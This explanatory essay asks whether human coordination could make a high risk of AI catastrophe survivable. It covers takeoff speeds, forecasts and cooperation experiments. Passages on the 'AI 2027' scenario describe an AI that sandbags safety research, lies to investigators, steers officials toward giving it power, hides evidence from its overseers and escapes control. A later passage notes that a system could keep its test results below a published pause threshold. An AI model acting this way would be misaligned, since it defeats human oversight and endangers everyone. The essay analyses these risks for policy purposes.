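# Can humanity's ability to coordinate in a crisis make a high risk of AI catastrophe survivable?

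## The argument that danger will bring people together

Many of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence think it could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control over its future. Some of them still expect things to turn out well. One reason they give is that governments, companies and the public will act together to avert the danger once it is plain. Crisis-coordination capacity is the ability to act together in time to avert a recognised danger. The coordination argument is that people will work together harder as the danger from AI grows, making the final risk much lower than the initial one.

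Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, made a much-quoted statement of the argument in June 2025 on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman, a computer scientist, asked for Pichai's p(doom) and gave his own as about 10%. The term is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Pichai gave no number, according to the podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*. Drawing on his own job, he said that a leader who aligns the incentives of a large organisation can achieve almost anything with it, but that it is "very tough to organize all of humanity that way". If p(doom) is actually high, however, he said that all of humanity will at some point line up to prevent the catastrophe. He called this a "self-modulating aspect" of the risk.

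The podcast's transcript gives two versions of his next remark. In the highlights clip that opens the podcast, Pichai says he is optimistic about p(doom), then adds "that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Taken literally, this denies that the risk is high. In the full exchange, about 46 minutes in, the transcript reads "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", but he goes on to say he has faith that humanity will rise to meet the moment. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) printed the remark with an ellipsis exactly where the clip has the words that reverse its meaning.

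The difference matters. If Pichai thinks the underlying risk is low, he is an ordinary optimist about the technology, and coordination has little work to do. If he thinks it is high, his optimism rests entirely on how people will respond. The second reading is much the likelier. His "but" about faith in humanity needs a danger in front of it, and a speaker who broke off after "that doesn't mean" and started again would leave exactly the words in the clip. (The transcript carries a notice that a human made it and that it may contain errors.)

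Some of the coverage strayed further from what Pichai said. The headline of Windows Central's *Google CEO claims the probability of AI causing existential doom* called the probability of doom itself "pretty high", though Pichai had said he was optimistic about it. PPC Land (2025), a marketing news site, credited him with a four-stage mechanism: awareness, cooperation, faster safety research and lower risk. It also cited precedents such as the ozone treaty and nuclear arms control. Pichai's answer on p(doom) is a short statement of confidence with no stages or historical cases, so other people have had to supply the reasoning.

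From here on, "underlying risk" means the probability of catastrophe if people do not step up their response, and "residual risk" means the probability after accounting for the expected response. On the more likely reading, Pichai is saying that underlying risk is high but residual risk is not.

People who publish p(doom) estimates rarely say whether they have assumed that danger will bring people together to prevent a catastrophe. Two people could agree on every technical question and still report 50% and 10% because only one of them expects that response. People also define doom differently. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The estimates collected there vary widely. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99.99% and Dario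 Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts it at 10% to 25%, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, says 10% to 20% but calls such numbers wild guesses.

### What the argument needs

Pichai's few sentences compress at least five premises:

1. The danger becomes visible, to the public and to the people with power to act, before the catastrophe itself.
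2. People agree on its cause, at least closely enough to agree on what has to stop or change.
3. They have time between recognising the danger and the point after which nothing helps.
4. They have means that work. These could be technical methods for keeping AI under control, or limits on its development backed by verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.
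5. Cooperating suits the main parties better than racing each other.

The premise about visibility looks stronger now than when Pichai spoke. In a September 2026 post, Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post got over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to keep AI systems to their intended goals, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task), called senators to a briefing.

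That week, though, people mostly saw other people's alarm rather than the danger itself. Many readers took Hubinger's post for a publicity blunder or for marketing ahead of Anthropic's share offering. Some in the field expect agreement only after a warning shot, an event that shows many people a danger without itself being the catastrophe. People who are alarmed may also fear different things. The fears described as doom include terrorists using AI to design a pathogen and AI systems escaping their operators' control, which require different measures. Someone worried only about terrorists may be content for a few trusted companies to race ahead with good security, but someone worried about loss of control sees those companies as the source of the danger.

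The time available to coordinate depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, which might take years or days. Governments might also not want to cooperate. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could step in to stop an AI danger, Vance said he did not know and asked what would happen if the United States paused and China did not.

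The five premises are matters of degree, except the one about time. A partly visible danger can bring a partial response, and a defender needs each premise to hold only well enough to reduce the risk substantially. But no response, however large, helps after the point of no return. Treating every premise as all-or-nothing can make the argument look weaker than it is. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all five would hold about a third of the time.

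### Sleepwalk bias

Pichai expected a strong response because he had faith in humanity. The philosopher Stefan Schubert had made a more careful case nine years earlier, in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). Schubert argued that people who forecast disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them. He called this error sleepwalk bias, because the forecasters imagine humanity walking into disaster asleep. Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would not act to prevent a bloody revolution, and many later writers predicted that the world would run short of resources. Schubert thought that in most such cases disaster was a real possibility, and that people avoided it through determined and inventive effort, as they often do when pressed.

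He proposed two causes. The first is that extending a trend takes less thought than working out how people will react to it. The second is that people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning describes what the speaker thinks will happen unless somebody acts. An engineer who tells a town that its dam will burst this winter may be giving a good warning but a poor prediction, because she expects the town to repair the dam after hearing her.

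Speakers have a motive to present a warning about what happens if nobody acts as a flat prediction of disaster. People know that somebody will act, so they can easily dismiss the warning. A flat prediction frightens them more, so it is more likely to prompt the work that proves it wrong. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's, finds this pattern in climate science, where experts are often more conservative in their papers than in the popular media. It attributes this to scientists' fear that a forecast allowing for society's response would calm the worry that drives the response. It recommends conditional predictions, with one probability if governments and companies do little and another if they do a lot. It also suggests that some of the wide disagreement over AI risk comes from people assuming different responses without saying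 so.

Schubert counted the Y2K problem among his examples. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and could misread 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent years repairing them, and January 1, 2000 passed with little disruption. The episode shows that organisations all over the world will do dull and expensive work against a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. It does not show how bad things would have been without the repairs, because the day would have been quiet whether the repairs had averted a disaster or the danger had been exaggerated. Y2K was also an easy case by the standard of the five premises. The date was known decades ahead, nobody disputed the cause, ordinary programmers could apply the fix, and no company gained on its rivals by leaving its software broken.

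Schubert's argument supports Pichai less than it first seems to. Schubert claimed only that sleepwalk bias is one reason to think forecasts lean pessimistic, and that other considerations may outweigh it. He allowed that stronger considerations on the other side might leave people too optimistic about human extinction overall, and he never said that people do not sleepwalk. Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*, had made a broader claim about how things actually turn out. His law of slow-moving disasters holds that whenever humanity can see such a disaster coming, it finds a way to avoid it. His examples were mass famine, nuclear war, the exhaustion of oil and the American national debt.

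Readers of Schubert's essay criticized Adams's list. Malthus, who supplied the famine example, had said that population would outrun food if nothing checked it, and had himself described the checks. The Cold War ended because the Soviet Union unexpectedly fell apart, so it is a poor example of people foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it. The readers also named disasters that happened despite ample warning, including the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries. One reader asked for a representative sample of past warnings with a count of how each turned out. We can only guess at the size of the bias without such a count, but the reader conceded that it would be hard to assemble.

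Schubert later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely, including a catastrophe that arrives too fast for anyone to react and doubt about whether it will occur at all. AI may well meet both. He guessed that forecasters vary their expectations too little from case to case, so they overestimate sleepwalking in most cases and underestimate it in some. If so, the bias gives little comfort to anyone who thinks AI belongs in the second group. Schubert also acknowledged that people who study extinction risk may have corrected for the error already, or overcorrected. Other errors push the opposite way. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* grew out of a 2018 draft on well-replicated biases that its author expected to impair people's judgement of AI risk.

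Amodei came close to Adams's version in January 2026, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity in the darkest circumstances has a way of finding the strength and wisdom it needs "seemingly at the last minute". He put his hopes in safety research, early legislation and a public that wants the risks addressed, and not in a halt, since the same essay calls stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a sceptical reply, compared this to the record of Inspector Clouseau and Buffy the Vampire Slayer. The joke has a serious point, because a species that had failed even once to escape extinction would not be around to look back. Any surviving species would therefore find an unbroken run of narrow escapes in its past, whether it was skilful or lucky.

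### A model of the response

A small model helps to show how much the coordination argument can deliver. It is an illustration only, and nobody has measured its inputs. Let u be the underlying risk and p the residual risk. Suppose people respond in proportion to the risk they still see ahead of them, so that the response removes a share kp of the underlying risk, where k stands for how strongly and how effectively they react. What remains is

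p = u(1 − kp), which rearranges to p = u/(1 + uk).

If the underlying risk is 50% and k = 2, the residual risk is 25%, because people see a 25% danger and their response removes half of the original 50%. With k = 8, the residual risk is 10%, because the response removes four fifths of the original. So someone can consistently believe that the underlying risk is "pretty high" and that the outcome will probably be fine.

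The right-hand column of the table covers the case where only half of all scenarios leave any time to respond. The underlying risk is the same in both halves, and people who have time respond to the danger in their own half.

| Underlying risk | Residual risk, k = 2 | Residual risk, k = 8 | k = 8, time to respond in half of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| 25% | 17% | 8% | 17% |
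| 50% | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| 90% | 32% | 11% | 50% |

The column for k = 8 is the most favorable to the coordination argument. The underlying risk rises ninefold from top to bottom, while the residual risk only about doubles. Even in this column, the residual risk never falls as the danger grows, so the model doesn't support the idea that a greater danger would leave people safer. This slow rise also depends on having time to respond. At an underlying risk of 50%, the half of scenarios with no time to respond contributes 25 percentage points, and no value of k can bring the total below that. Anyone defending a low residual risk therefore has to argue mainly about how often there will be time to respond, and only then about human solidarity.

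The other premises affect the result by changing k. If people perceive only a quarter of the real risk, a k of 8 works like a k of 2, and an underlying risk of 50% falls to 25% instead of 10%. If fear makes rivals hurry, k can even turn negative, and at minus 0.5 the same underlying risk rises to 67%. Pichai expects humanity to align "at some point", which suggests a less smooth response than the formula does. On that view, k stays near zero until the danger is undeniable and then jumps, so the outcome depends on whether the jump comes early enough.

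When fear drives the response, the residual risk stays above zero however large k is. If p fell to zero, nobody would have a reason to keep responding, and the risk would return to its underlying level. People can avoid this limit by responding to the underlying risk instead. Airlines keep servicing their aircraft even though crashes are rare, because they know what would happen if they stopped and because regulators require it. Conditional predictions are useful in practice for a similar reason, since they keep the underlying risk in view after the residual risk has fallen.

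The formula also shows how to find a forecast that doesn't defeat itself. Suppose the underlying risk is still 50%, k is still 2, and the public believes whatever a forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 50%, the public's response removes all the risk, so the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster announces zero, the public doesn't respond and the risk stays at 50%. Only a forecast of 25% remains true once announced. A reader commenting on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that such a figure always exists if the true probability changes smoothly with the announced one. However, people may not find it. If forecasters and the public each react only to the other's last move, the estimate swings between 50% and zero and never settles.

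The coordination argument can undermine itself, because people who hear that humanity always rallies have less reason to rally. Schubert warned that optimistic predictions may be self-defeating, just as pessimistic ones are. He thought it would be dangerous to let the idea of sleepwalk bias reduce anyone's efforts.

### The objection that each side waits for the other

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They discuss Pichai's remark in a section of the book's online supplement, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025). On visits to Washington, they often heard policymakers say that the AI companies had their systems under control, while people in the industry regularly said that regulation would fix the problem.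 They call Pichai a "particularly egregious example" because he runs a company building the technology but relies on humanity at large to deal with the danger. They argue that politicians who talk of winning the AI race likewise assume someone else will solve the technical problem of controlling superintelligence, since nobody wins the race if it remains unsolved. They concede that these politicians may have had only a race for better chatbots in mind. An adviser told them in June 2025 that Congress, with some important exceptions, did not believe the companies were working on superintelligence.

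The objection concerns the word "humanity" in Pichai's answer. The actors are particular legislatures and companies, and each can see widespread concern and conclude that the problem is being handled. *What are the odds?* (2025) describes the same weakness in safety measures generally. People who estimate risk by counting layers of protection tend to assume that the layers are independent, but one layer may be missing because another exists. Two independent safeguards that each fail 20% of the time both fail 4% of the time. If each exists only when the other does, the second adds much less protection than this calculation implies, and four nominal layers may protect only as well as two.

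A defender of the coordination argument can answer that the supplement describes mid-2025, when few people in power saw the danger, and that the argument predicts a weak response at that stage. The test is whether the response grows as alarm spreads, and by the summer of 2026 it had grown somewhat. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, five months after its chief executive dismissed a substantial slowdown as untenable.

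The defender can add that handing a problem to government is sometimes right. The signatories say that no company can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". If they are right, a technologist who asks for a law is asking for the one measure that could work. This fairly answers the charge of buck-passing, at least for those who sincerely lobby for the law. It is a weaker defense of Pichai's answer on the podcast, because he didn't ask anyone in particular to act.

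Yudkowsky and Soares could still say that Washington must decide whether to act on a petition, and the evidence on whether it will is mixed. In January 2026 Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest proposals, and he blamed the trillions of dollars a year to be made from AI. By June he found many of them more open to action, but feared that their first measures were at least a year behind the technology.

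## How much time a fast AI takeoff would leave

The coordination argument fails if the catastrophe arrives before people can organise against it, and many of its critics expect that. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI goes from automating computer programming to escaping human control within a year. The team prepared with about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

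### The months of "AI 2027"

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain uses each of its models to speed up research on the next, and the speedup is given as a multiplier. At 10x, the company learns as much about better ways to build AI in one month as its researchers would in ten months without AI.

| 2027 | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Research speed | What people do |
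|---|---|---|---|
| March | Outperform the best human programmers | 4x | Few people outside the company and the top of government know |
| June | Carry out most of the research | 10x | Human researchers struggle to keep up |
| August | Outperform people at all AI research | 25x | The White House grasps what is happening and concentrates on beating China |
| September | Run 300,000 copies, each thinking 50 times faster than a person | 50x | Safety researchers suspect the model and circulate a memo |
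| October | Much the same | at least 50x | A whistleblower leaks the memo, and a committee votes |
| November | Far outperform the best human researchers | 250x | China asks for a treaty to pause |
| December | Far outperform people at every intellectual task | 2,000x | Senior officials come to rely on its advice |

The two endings divide in October, when a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using the suspect model, Agent-4. In one ending it votes 6–4 to continue, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, with two votes switched, it decides 6–4 to slow down, and people survive.

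The public first hears of Agent-4 through a leak in October and the committee votes that same month, so outsiders have at most four and a half weeks to influence the decision. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe December as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future, which leaves at most 13 weeks after the leak. The White House understands the situation in August, so it has about five months.

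In those weeks, Congress issues subpoenas, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, with China and Russia joining in. In November the Chinese leader offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty, partly because his own safety experts have frightened him. OpenBrain's leaders ask the American President why he should stop when he is winning, and he lets the race continue. So the bad ending depends on motives as well as time, because the leading side turns down a treaty while there is still time to sign one.

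The good ending also involves little international cooperation, and the slowdown comes from a decision inside one country. The committee cuts the channel through which Agent-4's copies share their thoughts and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. In December, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a pause and an international inspection agency, but they agree on nothing because neither government trusts the other to keep a deal.

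The scenario is fiction, and its authors chose the vote to produce two endings from one starting point, so the vote isn't evidence of how a real committee would decide. The pace is also a guess. They thought the year's progress could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower, so the nine months from March to December could take anywhere from eight weeks to almost four years. At the slow end, the 13 weeks after the leak would become 15 months, which is long enough for a legislature to pass a law.

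### Why research could speed itself up

The speed of a takeoff depends on a feedback loop in which AI does research that produces better AI, which then does more research. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* explains that this loop does not have to accelerate. Each improvement adds to the research workforce, but the next improvement is harder to find because researchers take the easy ideas first. Progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

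Researchers express this condition with a number, r. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Software is twice as efficient if the same computer chips yield twice as much AI work. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the workforce. Each doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and a workforce twice as large carries it out. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

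2^(1/r) ÷ 2.

When r is greater than 1, the factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. The table shows the effect if the first doubling takes one month. Twenty doublings make the software about a million times as efficient.

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time taken, compared with the previous doubling | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | about 90 years |
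| 1 | 2 times | the same | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | about 8 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times | about 3 months |

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put r at about 1.2, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would slow down over time if r were below 1 and speed up if it were above 1, so the range covers both outcomes. They combined r with other estimates, including how much research would speed up when AI replaced human researchers, which they put at 2 to 32 times. Even if r is below 1, this initial speed-up could make progress many times faster than before for a while as it slowed down. They also assumed that software has some upper limit.

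Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion, one that needs no additional chips, would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same time. They also cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold gain could turn 30,000 AI systems doing research at the level of top human experts, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, into 30 million much more capable ones thinking 120 times faster. They call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

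By these figures, "AI 2027" describes a fast takeoff. In the story, OpenBrain is making a year of algorithmic progress every week by September, a pace that falls within the range of outcomes Davidson and Houlden gave a probability of about 20%. The outcome they considered more likely would still be hard on governments, because a legislature that spent a year on an AI law would finish it after three or more years' worth of technological progress.

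The loop could also run into practical obstacles. Training a new AI system from scratch takes months, and testing a new idea often takes a great deal of computing power, which adding researchers doesn't provide. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, examined both obstacles and found possible ways around them, but did not show that these would work. "AI 2027" also allowed for the shortage of computing power. It gave OpenBrain 300,000 superhuman researchers working at 50 times human speed, but estimated that they would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of only about 50.

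### Institutions that keep human speed

A fast AI takeoff would threaten coordination mainly because governments would not speed up with it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. They illustrate the problem by imagining the last century's discoveries compressed into ten years, while people still think and negotiate at their normal pace. In that scenario, the bombing of Hiroshima comes three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts just over a day. Robert Kennedy, who advised President Kennedy during the actual 13-day crisis, said that with only about 24 hours they would probably have acted much more aggressively.

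At that rate, a treaty that took two years to negotiate would come into force after 20 years' worth of technological change. Its definitions might no longer cover the systems that had worried the negotiators.

Governments could use AI to speed up their own work. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend removing bureaucratic obstacles to this and starting early on the design of new institutions. But AI helps only if it is trustworthy. In the bad ending of "AI 2027", senior officials consult OpenBrain's latest model for hours a day while it quietly steers them toward giving it more power. Officials would have to start using AI advice while they could still check it, and remain able to check it as the AI improved.

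In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a takeoff lasting decades would let people build new institutions and learn from mistakes. He thought one lasting months or years would leave too little time to create a new political system or surveillance regime, although people could apply the systems they already had. In a takeoff of minutes, hours or days, people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late, and the outcome would depend on earlier preparations.

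Bostrom's claim is that a fast takeoff would limit governments to the institutions they already have, not that it would make coordination impossible. Within days, a government can use an existing export-control office or a hotline to a rival capital, but it can't found an inspection agency, train its staff and persuade rivals to admit its inspectors. If he is right, defenders of the coordination argument should care more about what people build before the emergency than about how they behave during it.

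People are unlikely to build much until they agree that the danger is close, and Yudkowsky doubted that they ever would. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked groups of three students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who feigned indifference.

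Yudkowsky expected no event to act as a fire alarm for human-level AI. People leave when they hear a fire alarm because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for getting up. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of fire, since most alarms are false, but Yudkowsky thinks that people who see smoke and stay put are afraid of embarrassment rather than wasted effort.

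Yudkowsky did not expect experts to supply the signal either, because even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew in 1903. The physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first reactor. These examples show that experts can be surprised, but Yudkowsky picked them for that purpose, and experts have also wrongly announced many breakthroughs. The experiment tested strangers who had a few minutes and said little to each other, while scientists and officials can compare notes for years, publish their estimates and commission outside tests.

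### The case for a gradual takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential argument that the world would have more warning. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build AI slightly worse than an extremely powerful system before anyone builds that system. That weaker AI, he argued, will already have transformed economies and armies by the time the most powerful AI arrives.

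Christiano called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while at a more ordinary 3% it takes more than 20 years. Even his slow takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown. But it would give people years of visible disruption, smaller accidents and early attempts at regulation before the worst dangers, which would greatly strengthen the argument that they could coordinate in time.

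*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the long dispute that followed. Yudkowsky thinks progress can jump when a technology crosses a threshold. For example, adding a few bricks to a pile of uranium just below critical mass can start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Economic growth might also be a poor guide to the time remaining, because companies need years to reorganise around a new technology. An AI system confined to its developer's data centres could pass the point of no return before it affected GDP figures.

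Gradual progress can still be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* makes this point about an earlier model by Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the 2025 estimates. He predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that clearly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Four years is enough time to negotiate a treaty if governments start at the beginning.

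Christiano now expects much less time. In talks and an interview in November 2026, he predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until security and methods for controlling AI had improved. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) collects his statements and those of other forecasters. His new forecast is consistent with his 2018 argument, since weaker AI did arrive first and had given people several years of warning by 2026. But those years came before the takeoff, and governments have already spent most of them.

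### The evidence in late 2026

Many of these forecasts changed in response to a single investigation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It studied internal performance data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing roughly twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from growing over the next year.

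The estimate is less certain than the headline suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, which are easier for AI than open-ended research.

Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, judged that the company had probably crossed the threshold already. She calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but called this a naive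 extrapolation.

On November 10 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making Anthropic progress 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI, five months ahead of the schedule in "AI 2027". They all now think a company will probably be able to replace the world's best human AI researchers with AI in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*.

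The AI Futures forecasters had been much less alarmed shortly before. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had barely changed. Even under their most aggressive model, the speed-up they came to believe in three months later had less than a 4% chance. They named METR's estimate as the biggest single reason they changed their minds. If that estimate is too high, much of the change was a mistake, but if it is right, forecasters who had spent years studying this process nearly missed its start, which weakens the case for counting on early recognition.

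Even if METR's estimate is right, a runaway loop might not follow. AI could double the pace of a company's research by writing code and running experiments while people still supplied most of the new ideas. Human judgement would then limit progress, and the loop would accelerate less than the simple formula suggests until AI could supply ideas too. Nobody knows how long that would take. In "AI 2027" it takes about five months, from a superhuman programmer in March to a superhuman researcher in August.

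If the November forecasts are roughly right, people who take them seriously have about a year to act, far longer than the few weeks in "AI 2027". Those weeks begin when the public learns that something has gone wrong, but people could start earlier by acting on the forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", wants them to. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, and in November the project called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. It still thinks coordination is possible, provided that it begins before the takeoff is under way.

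METR's report led several well-known forecasters to revise their views publicly within two weeks, so it also worked a little like the fire alarm that Yudkowsky thought would never ring. But it didn't settle the matter, and Mowshowitz's survey of reactions includes a section titled "There Are Many Skeptics".

### Why unfamiliarity is a separate problem

People can respond very quickly to a familiar emergency. When a patient's heart stops, a hospital team starts treatment within a minute or two because its members have rehearsed the procedure and agree on what a stopped heart means. People facing a dangerous AI system might have no rehearsed procedure and no agreement on what the warning signs mean, and the system might be trying to deceive them. More time would not automatically solve these problems.

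"AI 2027" shows what goes wrong without a procedure for deciding on a shutdown. In August, officials and OpenBrain agree to set up an emergency shutdown system for data centres. When the committee votes in October, it can therefore shut them down, but nobody has settled what evidence would justify doing so. Its members have to write the rule and apply it in the same few weeks, with a rival two months behind and a great deal of money and power at stake.

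The evidence is also hard to interpret. Researchers find that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety research. They suspect that the model has been deliberately doing this work badly and that the noise disrupts the sabotage. Tools that look inside the model suggest it is thinking about deception, but these tools are known for false alarms. Worried researchers see a pattern of sabotage, while their colleagues attribute the same evidence to the usual oddities of a complicated machine. Some legislators want to stop AI because they fear unemployment, and others because they fear a loss of control.

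Real investigators already face a version of this problem. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race worse. But the redactions also force outsiders to judge how close an intelligence explosion is without seeing the best evidence.

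An AI system that wanted to avoid a shutdown could deliberately weaken the evidence that it was dangerous. A virus may spread before anyone notices symptoms, but it doesn't adjust its behaviour to get around the health ministry's plans. In the bad ending of "AI 2027", Agent-4's successor works out what evidence would make the committee stop the project and ensures that the committee never sees it. Even the early warning in the story may be optimistic. Kokotajlo and colleagues say it is very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4, in which case there would have been no memo to leak and no vote in October.

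A slower takeoff would help with some of this. Officials could rehearse, and the AI incidents of 2026 have already given them some practice. They could also decide in advance which test results would trigger a pause, so nobody would have to argue about the rule during the emergency. More time would help less with deception, because systems may get better at hiding their intentions as people get better at looking for them. A published threshold would be useful at any takeoff speed, but a capable enough system might read it and keep its test results just below it.

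## Whether greater danger produces more cooperation: laboratory games and race models

Time to respond helps only if people use it to cooperate, and the coordination argument assumes that they will cooperate more as the danger grows. Nobody can test that assumption by experimenting with AI catastrophe, but researchers have tested it in small games played for money, and theorists have modeled how self-interested competitors would behave in a dangerous race.

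### A shared target and a known chance of ruin

Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the standard experiment, published in 2008 as *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They put students into groups of six and gave each one €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and then saw what the others had paid. If the account reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had left, which was €20 for someone who had paid a fair share of €2 a round. If it fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability announced at the start.

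Ten groups played at each level of risk.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | What a player can expect if nobody pays | What a player keeps if all pay a fair share | Average collected | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | €118 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | €92 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | €73 | 0 of 10 |

People paid more when the danger was greater, as the coordination argument predicts. But half the groups failed even when the risk was 90%, although success would have left every player about five times better off than if nobody had paid. Those groups narrowly missed the target, so their members gave up about half their money and then usually lost the rest.

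The 10% and 50% rows are weaker evidence of failed cooperation than they look. At 10% risk, a group did better by ignoring the target, so missing it was not a failure to cooperate, and the €73 that players paid anyway was generous. At 50%, paying and not paying had the same expected payoff. Only the 90% groups show whether people cooperate when doing so clearly leaves them better off, and there were just ten of these groups, so the result fits a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

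The chance of loss in Milinski's game also stays fixed however much the players have paid, so the game doesn't test whether people contribute less as a danger recedes. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* notes that most models of the dilemma also hold the risk fixed, although people's perception of a real danger shifts as policies change.

### A threshold that nobody can locate

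Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to contribute to avoid a loss. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg varied what players knew. Some groups of ten knew that they needed 150 contributions to avoid a heavy loss, while others knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200. Before contributing, groups could propose a collective target and members could pledge individual amounts, but neither was binding.

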